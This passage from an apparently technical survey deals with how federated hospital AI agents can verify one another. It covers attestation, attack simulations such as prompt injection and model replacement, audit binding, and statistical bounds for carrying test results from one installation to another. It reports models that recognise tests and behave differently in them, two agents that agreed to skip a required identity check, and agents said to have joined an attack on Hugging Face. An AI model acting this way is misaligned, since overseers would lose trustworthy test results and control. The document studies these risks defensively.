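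The checks didn't interfere with ordinary work. Agents completed 91% of benign tasks without them and 92% with them, in 90 trials each, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

The overall figure of 84% is an average over cases that Nguyen and Husain chose mainly to test the boundaries their design protects, so it doesn't estimate what share of real attacks the design would stop. If half the attacks on a hospital were prompt injections and the other half resembled the average of the remaining 13 cases, the figure would be about 69%.

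Some of the underlying numbers are also weaker than they look in the table. For three cases (an expired certificate, an authority that vouches for another organisation's agent, and an altered system prompt), Nguyen and Husain measured results only without checks and with the check that should stop the attack, and filled in the other columns by reasoning. When these cases are left out, the overall figure rises from 40% to 80%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

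Four of the five judge models were also tested, so they could grade their own transcripts. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, which limits any one judge's influence but wouldn't reveal a mistake they all made. Some runs with no checks, or with only the identity check, produced empty replies, which the judges may have scored as real answers.

### A replaced model with a valid certificate

In the model-replacement case, someone secretly runs the registrar's agent on GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of the approved model. The agent still has its key and certificate, so it passes the identity and certificate checks. Nothing prompts the substitute model to refuse, because it is only doing the registrar's work. The attack therefore succeeded in every trial under those two checks, and failed in every trial once the configuration check was on. The configuration check also stopped every attack that used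 an altered system prompt or a tampered tool.

The 0% result is good evidence that a certificate gives no information about the model behind a key. The 100% result is less informative because the whole federation ran in a single process, and the check compared the approved model with whatever that process reported. If the report is accurate, the comparison is bound to find the difference. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that someone who controls the host could make it report false values. Hardware-backed attestation would make this harder, but they haven't built it.

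### Permission to read but not to write

The most important permission rule lets organisations read one another's data but not change it. In one run without checks, the first organisation told the second to mark a student as graduated in the second's own records, and the second's agent did so. With the checks on, the request passed the first three checks, but the permission rule blocked the change when the agent tried to save it. Over all trials of this case, the rule raised the share of attacks that failed from 16% to 71%. Nguyen and Husain say it did not stop every attack because it applies only when an agent calls the function that writes to a database.

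This rule would work poorly for hospitals. It would stop C's assistant from changing a prescription in A's records but would allow C to read the patient's medication list, which is what worries A. A separate rule blocks reads of more than one record, but it applies only at the financial aid office. A hospital would need limits on who may read which record, like those in the doctor's chain of grants.

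Nguyen and Husain left delegation tokens out of the simulation because one monitor had access to every action and the origin of each request. In a real federation, C's monitor might receive only a request from B. To apply a rule that depends on the request's origin, it would have to rely on B's report of that origin or check a signed chain.

### After the first hop

The simulation checks the requester's key and certificate once, where the request enters the federation, and it checks the configuration of the first agent to receive the request. If that agent passes the request to another office or organisation, the simulation does not check the next agent's configuration. Between organisations, the only entry check is whether the receiving side has revoked its partner, although the permission rules still apply to every read and write.

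From the second agent onwards, the experiment assumes that trust is transitive, which A can't take for granted. If A's assistant passed the configuration check and then asked B's for help, the simulation would accept B's answer even if someone had replaced B's model. The 100% figure for replaced models applies only to an agent whose configuration the monitor checks. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment should send the signature and certificate with every hop and check the receiving agent each time.

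When a request arrives from outside in the simulation, the receiving organisation checks the model, tools and prompt of *its own* agent before that agent answers. This check protects a hospital against tampering on its own premises, but the hospital learns nothing from it about the installation that sent the request. The simulation therefore doesn't test, even at the first hop, whether one organisation can verify another's configuration.

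Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package that can check the caller. The caller's organisation writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiver compares this report with the token. They credit this check with stopping the replaced model, the tampered tool and the altered prompt, but their results come from the simulation, not the package.

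If C used the package to send a request to A, C would supply both sets of values being compared, since its certificate authority records the approved values and its host reports the current ones. If the check succeeded, A would know that C's assistant matches the configuration C has approved, as long as C's host reports the current values accurately. A would still have to decide whether that configuration is acceptable.

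## When a test result at one installation holds at another

Suppose hospital A has checked the configuration and system prompt of hospital C's assistant and found nothing wrong. A still doesn't know how often the assistant gives dangerous advice. Hospital B has put 3,000 clinical questions to its own assistant without getting a dangerous answer, and A would like to apply that result to C instead of repeating the tests. It can if C's installation has the same configuration as B's, receives similar inputs, and behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. If a condition fails only slightly, part of the result may still apply to C.

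### Why a matching hash doesn't settle behaviour

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes a Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, a framework for organisations that give AI agents their own accounts and access rights. It distinguishes *substrate attestation* from *behavioural attestation*. Substrate attestation covers the hardware and the software on it, so it is roughly the same as configuration attestation. It can establish that an agent runs the measured code on genuine hardware, but not what the agent will do there.

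For some programs, a matching hash is enough to establish how the program will behave. If a program calculates a dose from a patient's weight by a fixed formula, anyone with the approved code can work out its answer for every weight. Kurtz and Krawiecka accept that attesting the substrate amounts to attesting the behaviour when the code is fixed and its path is deterministic. An agent built on a language model is different because its next step depends on everything it has read so far, and nobody can work out its answers from the weights without running it.

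Turning off the random choice of words would still leave far too many possible inputs to check, and it may not even make the answers repeatable. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a test in which one large model gave 80 different completions in 1,000 runs with the randomness turned off. The number of requests a server processes together can change the output.

Behavioural attestation therefore has to come from tests or from records of the system in operation. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) uses such records for AI agents on shared high-performance computers. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from the job it is authorised to do.

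*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to provide evidence that a single answer passed through a guardrail. A public program contains the guardrail and runs the operator's private agent behind it. Protected hardware then signs the hash of that program together with a hash of the question and the answer. Hospital A could confirm that an answer from C had passed through a named drug-safety filter without seeing C's prompt, but it wouldn't learn how many dangerous answers the filter misses.

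Records of behaviour are more useful if A also knows which machine produced them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes that each entry in an agent's signed action log refer to a fresh attestation of the platform. A reviewer could then establish what the agent did, who authorised it, and what state the machine was in at the time.

### How Attestable Audits ties a score to a model

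A test report is of little use to A if nobody can tell which system it describes. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) split a safety claim into two assertions: that some configuration had the claimed property, and that people who use the system's name today reach that same configuration. They call a claim *bound* if a later party can reliably get from the name to the configuration the evaluators tested. An unbound claim may be true of some system, but A can't tell whether C runs that system.

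Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to bind a score to exact weights, even when the developer wants to keep the weights secret and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret. Both send their files to a trusted execution environment, and the procedure is as follows:

1. If the model is too large, the developer first has a protected environment *quantise* it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The hardware signs the hashes of the original and the smaller version, so that others can confirm that one came from the other.
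2. For the audit, a fresh environment starts and creates a key pair. The hardware signs the public key together with measurements of the software that has started.
3. The developer and the auditor check this signature. The developer then encrypts the model with the new key and uploads it, and the auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
4. The environment hashes the uploads, runs the test program on the model in a sandbox, and produces one overall score.
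5. The hardware signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and to the measurements of the environment. The statement goes into a public log.
6. When the developer later offers the model to users, another protected environment fetches the statement from the log and hashes the model it has received. If the hash differs from the audited one, the environment stops.
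7. Each answer to a user comes with a signature that covers the model's hash, the question, the answer and the score.

If C ran its assistant this way, A could confirm that an answer came from the model with the published score and wouldn't need B to vouch for C. A would still rely on the hardware maker and on the auditor's choice of questions.

The scheme covers a model rather than a whole installation. It has no step for C's system prompt, tools or stored memories, and each user session starts with empty memory. C's software could put its own instructions in front of every question, and the signatures would still be valid even though the auditor had tested the model without those instructions. To bind a score to C's installation, someone would have to load the prompt, tool list, sampling settings and guardrails before the test and hash them along with the weights.

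The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with protection, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without it, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the protected run therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor run. They report 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the unprotected run.

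Newer hardware should reduce this considerably. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that protected environments couldn't span several graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems where they can, using encrypted links between the processors.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of a proprietary model with secret questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside a protected environment with a graphics processor. No model had processed these prompts before. Trask and colleagues estimate the computing overhead at less than 5%, based on earlier measurements, and regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

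The demonstration needed more trust in Google than the design is meant to require. The design lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Adapting Gemini's code to this rule would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could inspect all of it or check all of it against the list, and AVERI accepted that. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report. The procedure ends when the environment releases the result, so a hospital that uses Gemini afterwards gets no evidence that it has reached the tested version. Steps 6 and 7 of the earlier scheme would have provided that evidence.

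### How much of B's result reaches C

Let p be the probability that B's assistant fails on a request drawn at random from those that B receives. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For B's 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This holds only if the tests are independent and the grader catches every failure. If B wrote 300 questions and asked each in ten wordings, the 3,000 tests might provide little more evidence than 300 would, and the bound would be close to 1%.

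Now suppose C runs an identical system but receives different requests. *Total variation distance* measures how different the two mixes are. To find it, take any set of possible requests, compare its share of B's requests with its share of C's, and look for the set with the largest gap. The distance d is 0 if the mixes are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. The failure rates then satisfy

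failure rate at C ≤ failure rate at B + d

This is because a given request is equally likely to fail at either hospital. C's failure rate can be higher only because C gets certain requests more often, and these extra requests make up at most a share d of its total. In the worst case, the assistant fails on all of them.

With a distance of 0.05, B's result allows a failure rate of up to 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% at C. This could happen if 5% of C's requests concerned children's doses, B never received any, and the assistant got every one wrong. Even a million clean tests at B would leave the bound at C just above 5%. About 60 clean tests on a random sample of C's own requests would give A a bound of 5%, which is about what A gets from the 3,000 tests at B.

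A can do much better if it knows that B's requests include every type that C receives. Suppose the two hospitals publish these figures:

| Type of request | Share at B | Share at C | C's share ÷ B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult prescriptions | 70% | 65% | 0.93 |
| Test results | 28% | 29% | 1.04 |
| Children's doses | 2% | 6% | 3.00 |

The distance between these mixes is again 0.05. But no type is more than three times as common at C as at B, so C's failure rate can be at most three times B's. The bound is 0.3% instead of 5.1%. This calculation assumes that the assistant fails equally often on a given type at both hospitals. If "children's doses" means teenagers at B and newborn babies at C, the table leaves out the most important difference between the hospitals.

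A change to the system adds another term. Let e be the difference between how often C's version and B's version would fail on C's requests:

failure rate at C ≤ failure rate at B + d + e

If C's different prompt makes the assistant fail on an extra 2% of requests (e = 2%), the bound rises from 5.1% to 7.1%. A can't work out e by comparing the hashes, because a corrected spelling mistake and a deleted safety rule both produce a completely different hash. To estimate e, A would need somebody to run both versions on a sample of C's requests.

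### One set of weights, many providers

Even without deliberate changes, two operators that name the same model may run different configurations. Ristea and Mavroudis studied the "system_fingerprint" field, which OpenAI documented as identifying the configuration behind each answer. Between March and May 2026, they collected 11,600 observations for each of six model names, using the same prompt and settings, and found between 37 and 223 different fingerprints per name. Even for dated versions, which many researchers treat as fixed, the most common fingerprint never accounted for more than 19% of the answers.

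A new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the field covers, and a change of server might alter it. But the finding means that A can't use the model's name or this field to establish that C is using the configuration B tested.

Open weights don't remove the problem either. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, publishes a test for companies that serve them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that it does so because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers. The test sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider and compares the model's decisions to call a tool with those of Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *k2 verifier*.

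vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how large the gap can be. An engineer ran the test on the published K2 weights with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Over about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service had made 1,286 valid tool calls, but the vLLM installation made only 218. The weights weren't to blame. The software left out a marker that tells the model to begin its reply, garbled some empty messages, and threw away valid calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual format.

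After Moonshot corrected the template that formats prompts, valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the results table, or 971 according to the text. Another 318 calls remained invalid, and the model sometimes called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a separate component that vLLM lacked. A hospital's assistant with the original fault might never consult the drug-interaction database, even though its weights would match the approved hash.

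This case is early and unusually bad, but Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes differences between the official Kimi service and other providers as widespread, and attributes many of the early complaints to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot has a commercial interest in making its own service look best, though it also helps other providers fix their software. Moonshot's six current checks cover image reading and long calculations as well as tool calls. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is a lot of work for a hospital that wants to check 30 peers.

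Outright substitution of one model for another seems much rarer. Parikh tested 96 *endpoints* (each is one provider's service for one model) covering 13 open models. He asked each endpoint 96 questions such as "Name a sound", four times each, and compared the one-word answers with the profiles of 94 models. The answers identified the claimed model at 92 endpoints. Of the other four, one sold Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one matched the claimed model with its reasoning turned off, and two were unresolved.

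The same data show why passing an identity test isn't enough. Answers at 22 endpoints differed from those of other providers of the same model, even though 18 of the 22 had passed the test. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before answering on nearly every call at 11 of its 15 endpoints, but never at three others. Parikh also found 19 endpoints that charged for more input than their peers for the same message, which suggests that their providers had added text or used a different template.

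Some differences between providers are harmless. *DiFR* (2025) compared several public services for Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy, using about 500,000 tokens per provider. Some providers' outputs diverged from the reference far more than others', but a harmless change of template can produce the same signal as heavy compression. Such a test can show A that C's system differs from B's, but A then has to find out whether C's is less safe.

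### Compressed and retrained models

Providers often quantise a model to save memory, and an identity test may not detect this. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by testing the limits of their factual knowledge. When this method was used on GLM-4.7 at five providers that stored the weights in 8 or 4 bits, the result didn't change. That is useful for checking which model a provider serves, but not if A wants to know whether a 16-bit model's safety results apply to a 4-bit version.

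In a small comparison by Schnabl and colleagues, with 500 prompts per benchmark, a 4-bit Llama answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the 16-bit version answered 58.9%. The 4-bit version produced toxic text in 2.4% of cases and the 16-bit version in 2.6%. The two versions also ran on different software with different limits on input length, so quantisation may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

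The toxicity rates are similar, but they correspond to only about 12 and 13 failures, so the true rates could differ by nearly two percentage points in either direction. This also weakens the part of the *Attestable Audits* scheme that lets an audit of the quantised model count as a valid approximation for the original. The signed hashes prove that one model came from the other, but not that e is small.

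Further training can do much more damage. Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful request. Ordinary training data without harmful content also weakened the models' refusals, though less. These models are old, and newer ones may hold up better. Still, if C trains the shared model on its own discharge letters, A should treat it as a new model until someone retests it.

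### The same model with different patients

This problem arose in medicine before language models. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

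The difference may not be due entirely to the patients, because Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently than Epic had in development. The bounds above assume that B and C count the same events as failures. If they don't, A can't compare their failure rates, even when the software and the patients are identical.

The safest solution is to test at C. Trask and colleagues mention MedPerf, a platform that evaluates medical models at the institutions that hold the data, so patient records never leave the hospital. Similarly, C could run an agreed test on a sample of its own past requests and share only the number of failures. A would then have a bound on the failure rate for C's actual mix of requests, provided it had reason to believe C drew the sample fairly and reported the number correctly.

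### Tests that a model can recognise

The calculations also assume that B's assistant behaves the same in tests as on the wards. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If so, a clean test record may show only how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

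In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. More capable models have appeared since, so the figure is probably out of date. The experiment measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one.

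Suppose B's assistant recognises 90% of B's 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining 300 tests are informative, so the bound on its failure rate in real use is about 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the 3,000 clean results give no bound on that rate.

Keeping the questions secret, as Trask and colleagues do, prevents a developer from training on them. But a model may still recognise a secret question if it looks like an exam, with a tidy case history and five possible answers. B could instead reuse past requests from doctors, with their abbreviations and missing details, and compare the results with a sample of answers from ordinary use. Ristea and Mavroudis similarly advise outside parties who check a provider's model to send questions that blend in with normal traffic, because a provider that can identify the checks could tune its system to pass them.

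### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Good test results for every installation don't show that the installations are safe together. Reid and colleagues warn of failures that arise between agents and that no single organisation's controls can address. At the extreme, a group of agents may acquire abilities that none of its members has and nobody authorised.

One reason is that working in a group changes an agent's inputs. B tested its assistant on questions from doctors, but in a federation the assistant also receives messages from other assistants. If these messages look nothing like the doctors' questions, d may be close to 1, and B's 3,000 tests provide almost no evidence of how the assistant will handle them.

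A group can also fail when each member would pass its own tests. Suppose C's assistant reports the total daily dose of a drug, and B's assistant, which normally receives single doses, recommends giving that amount three times a day. Each assistant follows the convention its hospital used to test it, but the patient gets three times the right dose.

Kurtz and Krawiecka call this the *composition problem* when it concerns an agent's tools. A tool that reads patient records and a tool that sends e-mail may each have a valid attestation, but together they let the agent send records out of the hospital. The same could happen if the tools belonged to two agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka also mention an experiment in which two agents agreed to skip part of a required identity check, against their stated policy. This is another reason to keep such checks outside the language model.

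Much larger groups have failed too. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

The hospitals could test their assistants as a group and bind the result to the hashes of all their configurations. The result would then hold only for that group, and a new prompt at any one hospital would require another test. A federation of 30 hospitals has 4,060 possible groups of three, which is too many to test. Monitoring the agents in operation avoids this problem, and AEGIS already looks for suspicious patterns across agents that share a computer cluster. It can do this because it observes the whole cluster. In a federation, however, each hospital sees only its own part unless the others share their records.

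## Accepting a verification that someone else carried out

If each of 30 hospitals examined all the others, the federation would need 870 examinations, and many of them would soon be out of date. Makers of cars, food and medical equipment have long had a similar problem. Their industries have institutions that let one examination count for many products or customers, and a federation could copy some of these institutions.

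### Who checks the checker

Suppose hospital C holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A *certification body*, usually a private company, has audited C and issued the certificate. An *accreditation body*, often a national one, has examined whether the certification body is competent to do such audits. Accreditation bodies from other countries regularly evaluate that accreditation body.

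This last layer lets a certificate count abroad. For many years the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran an arrangement under which members treat one another's certificates to a given standard as equivalent (IAF, 2023). In October 2023, its signatories included 84 accreditation bodies, representing 93 economies (IAF, 2023). A new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over this arrangement and a similar one for laboratories on 1 January 2026. The existing requirements still apply, and the old marks should remain in use until 2029 or later, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a guide to the change from the American accreditation body ANAB.

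The signatories have in effect agreed to treat recognition as transitive. If A's national body recognises C's, and C's has accredited the company that audited C, A can accept the certificate without investigating C's national body or the auditor. Each layer examines how the one below it does its checking, which gives A evidence for referral trust that it lacked when B recommended C.

However, no higher body checks the accreditation bodies. They evaluate one another, so they could all miss the same thing. This is a particular concern for AI because AI auditing is new. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on public information up to August 2026. It finds that most have relatively well-prepared institutions but are weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. If countries recognised one another's AI audits before they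 had competent auditors, a certificate based on a poor audit in one country would be accepted in all of them.

A also needs to know what the auditors examined. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, so the auditors check whether C has procedures for things like assessing risks, and whether its staff follow them. They don't measure how often C's assistant gives dangerous advice.

An audit of a manufacturer's procedures can miss serious faults in its products, as happened with PIP, a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, audited PIP's quality system under EU rules for medical devices. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the business records or the implants. In 2010, French regulators found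 that PIP had been using industrial silicone. The court held that such a body has no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, although it must act on evidence that something is wrong. A clinic that bought the implants because of the certificate was relying on an examination of PIP's procedures. For the same reason, an accredited laboratory's test of C's assistant would give A more relevant evidence than an accredited auditor's review of C's management.

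### Approving a type and checking the copies

In the EU, regulators approve cars by type. A manufacturer submits a representative vehicle to the approval authority of one member state. The authority has the vehicle tested and checks that the factory can keep building cars to the same specification. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity with every car of that type, and the other member states have to accept the certificate. The authority also returns to check that production still matches the approved type.

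A federation could similarly have an accredited laboratory test one configuration thoroughly and publish its hashes as reference values. Remote attestation would then take the place of the production checks. It would also cover more than those checks do, since inspectors can examine only some of the cars from a factory, while A can compare the hashes of every installation.

Type approval would work worse in another respect, because operators often change an installation's prompt, tools or memory. An approval would therefore have to forbid changes to these parts or state how far an operator may change them. Hospital C, which wrote its own system prompt, would probably be running an unapproved type. Its patients may also differ from the cases in the laboratory's tests.

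With type approval, any mistake in the original test also affects every unit. About 11 million Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Comparing each car with the approved type couldn't reveal this, because the approved type had the same software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving two of the models on ordinary roads, where one emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. A language model that recognises tests could cause the same problem in a federation even if every hash matches.

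### Visiting 5 sites out of 25

A hospital group with 25 sites may want one certificate for all of them. If the sites do very similar work, auditors don't have to visit every one. IAF's rules for this are in a document known as MD 1, whose current edition, Issue 3, dates from 18 October 2023. IAF still lists it in its online archive with no successor. ISMS-AC's *ＩＭＳ認証機関認定の実施に係る指針ＭＤ1* (2023), a Japanese accreditation centre's translation of this edition, gives the minimum number of visits. Here x is the number of sites, and auditors round every result up:

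- initial audit: √x
- surveillance audit, every year: 0.6√x
- recertification: √x, or 0.8√x if the management system has proved effective since the last certification.

For 25 sites, that means 5 visits at first, 3 in each surveillance year, and 4 or 5 for recertification. The auditors also examine the group's central function at least once a year. IAS (2021) gives the same square-root formula for initial audits under the previous edition. Very small organisations save few visits. European Accreditation has ruled that auditors can't simply alternate between the sites of a two-site organisation, because they have to visit both at the initial audit and again for recertification.

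How much would these visits find? If the auditors choose 5 of the 25 sites at random and one site has a serious problem, the chance that they don't visit it is 20/25, or 80%. If five sites have the problem, the chance of missing all of them is

20/25 × 19/24 × 18/23 × 17/22 × 16/21 ≈ 29%

The same calculation for larger groups gives:

| Sites | Visits (√x) | Chance of missing a single bad site | Chance of missing every bad site if a fifth are bad |
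|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 80% | 29% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 400 | 20 | 95% | 1% |

So the square-root rule is good at finding widespread problems in a large group but poor at finding isolated ones, and it becomes less likely to find an isolated problem as the group grows. That is a drawback for Hospital A, which usually wants to know about one particular site.

In practice, the choice is only partly random. MD 1 requires 25% of the sample to be random, which is 2 sites out of 5. The auditors choose the other three to be as different as possible, taking into account complaints, earlier audit results and the size of each site. This should work better than random choice when a bad site has attracted complaints. If the bad site has shown no warning signs and isn't among the three chosen, the chance that the two random visits also miss it is 20/22, or 91%. The auditors must also tell the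 central function which sites they will visit and leave it time to prepare, although the notice can be short.

Attestation could improve on this for AI installations. A group could check the hashes at all 25 sites every day, because that takes little effort, and save the visits for things a hash can't show, such as whether doctors really review the assistant's messages before it sends them.

A group's certificate covers the management system of the whole organisation. If C belongs to the group, the certification body may issue a document about C, but the document has to make this clear and can't be in C's name or imply that C itself holds a certificate. The auditors may never have visited C. In a three-year cycle with one initial and two surveillance audits, they need to make only 11 site visits, so at least 14 of the 25 sites could go unvisited before recertification.

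A serious failure at one site counts against all of them. If auditors find a major breach of the standard at C, the whole group can't get its certificate until C corrects the breach, and the group can't avoid the delay by dropping C from the application. If a site later stops meeting the conditions, the group loses its certificate. This gives the central function a strong reason to supervise its sites.

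Hospitals A, B and C couldn't obtain a joint certificate by sampling, because MD 1 excludes independent organisations that another organisation has brought together under a single management system. Separate companies can qualify, such as the shops in a franchise chain, but a central function must have the authority to set the rules, audit every site and order corrections. If the three hospitals gave a central function that authority over their installations, they would have something close to what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, and would no longer be a federation.

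MD 1 appears to apply to multi-site certificates under ISO/IEC 42001. According to IAF, it is mandatory for certification bodies that audit management systems under the general standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on that standard and adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). But if a standard has specific requirements for multi-site audits, they take precedence over MD 1, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 has a clause on multi-site sampling, 9.1.5 (ISO/IEC, 2025). A hospital group should therefore treat MD 1's square-root rule as the default and check whether that clause changes it.

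### When a change ends the approval

An approval applies to the system that somebody examined, so people relying on it need a rule for which changes invalidate the approval. The EU's AI Act has such a rule for high-risk systems, which include those used to triage emergency patients.

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered. A system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even if only its current operator will go on using it. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined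 it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

This legal test can give a different answer from a comparison of hashes. For an assistant that prioritises emergency patients, some examples might be:

| Change | Does a software hash change? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| C corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| C deletes the instruction to ask about allergies | Yes | Probably, if the assistant no longer meets the Act's requirements |
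| The model learns from new cases, within limits that the provider documented in advance | Yes | No |
| The provider extends the intended purpose from adults to children | No | Very probably |

In the last row, the approval lapses even though every hash matches.

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including emergency triage, the provider assesses the system itself. A would then depend on the provider's judgement of both the original system and any later change. Other procedures apply to AI in products such as medical devices, where an outside body may have to take part. If C makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, Article 25 treats C as its provider, with the provider's duties.

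These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A federation that wants such a rule sooner has to put it in its own agreement. Listing permitted changes in advance could make the rule easier to apply. For example, B's test results for C might remain valid when C updates its drug database but lapse as soon as C edits its prompt.

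### Four conditions that A sets alone

Accreditation and type approval need institutions that AI federations mostly lack. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) proposes something that A could use without those institutions, although it covers a much narrower claim.

The proposal concerns *executors*, small programs that carry out the steps of an AI workflow. An executor can only return a description of an action, such as sending a message or writing a file. A separate program, the interpreter, checks this description against the operator's rules before doing anything. To enforce the restriction on executors, the operator converts each one into WebAssembly, a format in which a program must list every outside function it uses. If all of these functions are on a *whitelist* of harmless functions, a certifier signs a *purity certificate* for the executor's hash.

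When C deals with A, it sends the certificate together with a signed description of the software environment in which the executor ran. A accepts this record only if four conditions hold:

1. The hash of C's whitelist is among those that A accepts.
2. A trusts C's *runtime*, the software that runs the WebAssembly program.
3. A trusts the certifier.
4. C's whitelist version is at least as recent as the oldest that A allows.

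McCann calls this a *compatibility predicate*. A chooses all the accepted values and doesn't need B's opinion or an agreement with C. Acceptance isn't transitive, as a small example shows. Assume that everyone's records meet the first three conditions and that the versions are as follows:

| Hospital | Whitelist version it uses | Oldest version it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
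| C | 4 | 3 |

A accepts B because 6 is at least 5, and B accepts C because 4 is at least 3. But A rejects C because 4 is less than 5. A could rely on B's decision only if A's policy were at least as lenient as B's on all four points. A could compare the policies, but checking C's record directly is simpler. In McCann's measurements, checking one of the larger executors took about 50 microseconds.

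If C's record passes, A has evidence that the executors in C's workflow can act only through the interpreter. That is useful if the interpreter has good rules, such as a ban on sending patient data to a search engine, but the certificate doesn't establish that it does. As McCann points out, an executor can put confidential data in the address of a web request and still count as pure. The certificate doesn't cover the language model either, because the executor only describes the request that the interpreter will send to the model. If the system prompt reaches the executor as an input, C can rewrite the prompt without affecting the certificate.

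McCann argues that A gets this assurance without having to trust the certifier or C's environment individually. That seems too strong, because two of A's four conditions are lists of certifiers and runtimes that it trusts. A would need the program to check an executor's functions itself, but the record contains only the program's hash. The design also doesn't require trusted hardware to confirm the description of the environment, so C could name an approved runtime and use a different one.

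The design also has no way to revoke a single certificate. If someone discovers that a function on an old whitelist isn't harmless, A can raise the minimum version, but A will then reject every peer that hasn't updated, including those whose executors never use that function. McCann leaves open whether two systems that each follow their own rules still do so when one calls the other. The question is hard partly because the caller receives evidence of the other system's run only afterwards. McCann works for Mashin, the company that develops the system. The paper's measurements cover four executors on one kind of computer, and it reports no trial between organisations.

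### Evidence that C doesn't control

Nearly everything in such a record comes from C's side. If someone has broken into C's system, the system can sign a record of an event that never happened, and the valid signature makes the record look reliable. Li and Xia call this *evidence laundering*.

Li and Xia propose a test for when A needs more than C's own account. They apply it to one specific claim at a time. A might have to decide, for example, whether a doctor at C has authorised C's assistant to read this patient's medication list for today's treatment. The test has three conditions:

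1. The claim depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls. C has the doctor's instruction, while A controls access to the record.
2. Somebody has to act on the claim without letting its producer control both the claim and the evidence for it. A is in this position, because it has to decide whether to release the list.
3. People must still be able to check or dispute the claim if something goes wrong, for instance if the doctor withdraws the permission or the two hospitals' logs disagree.

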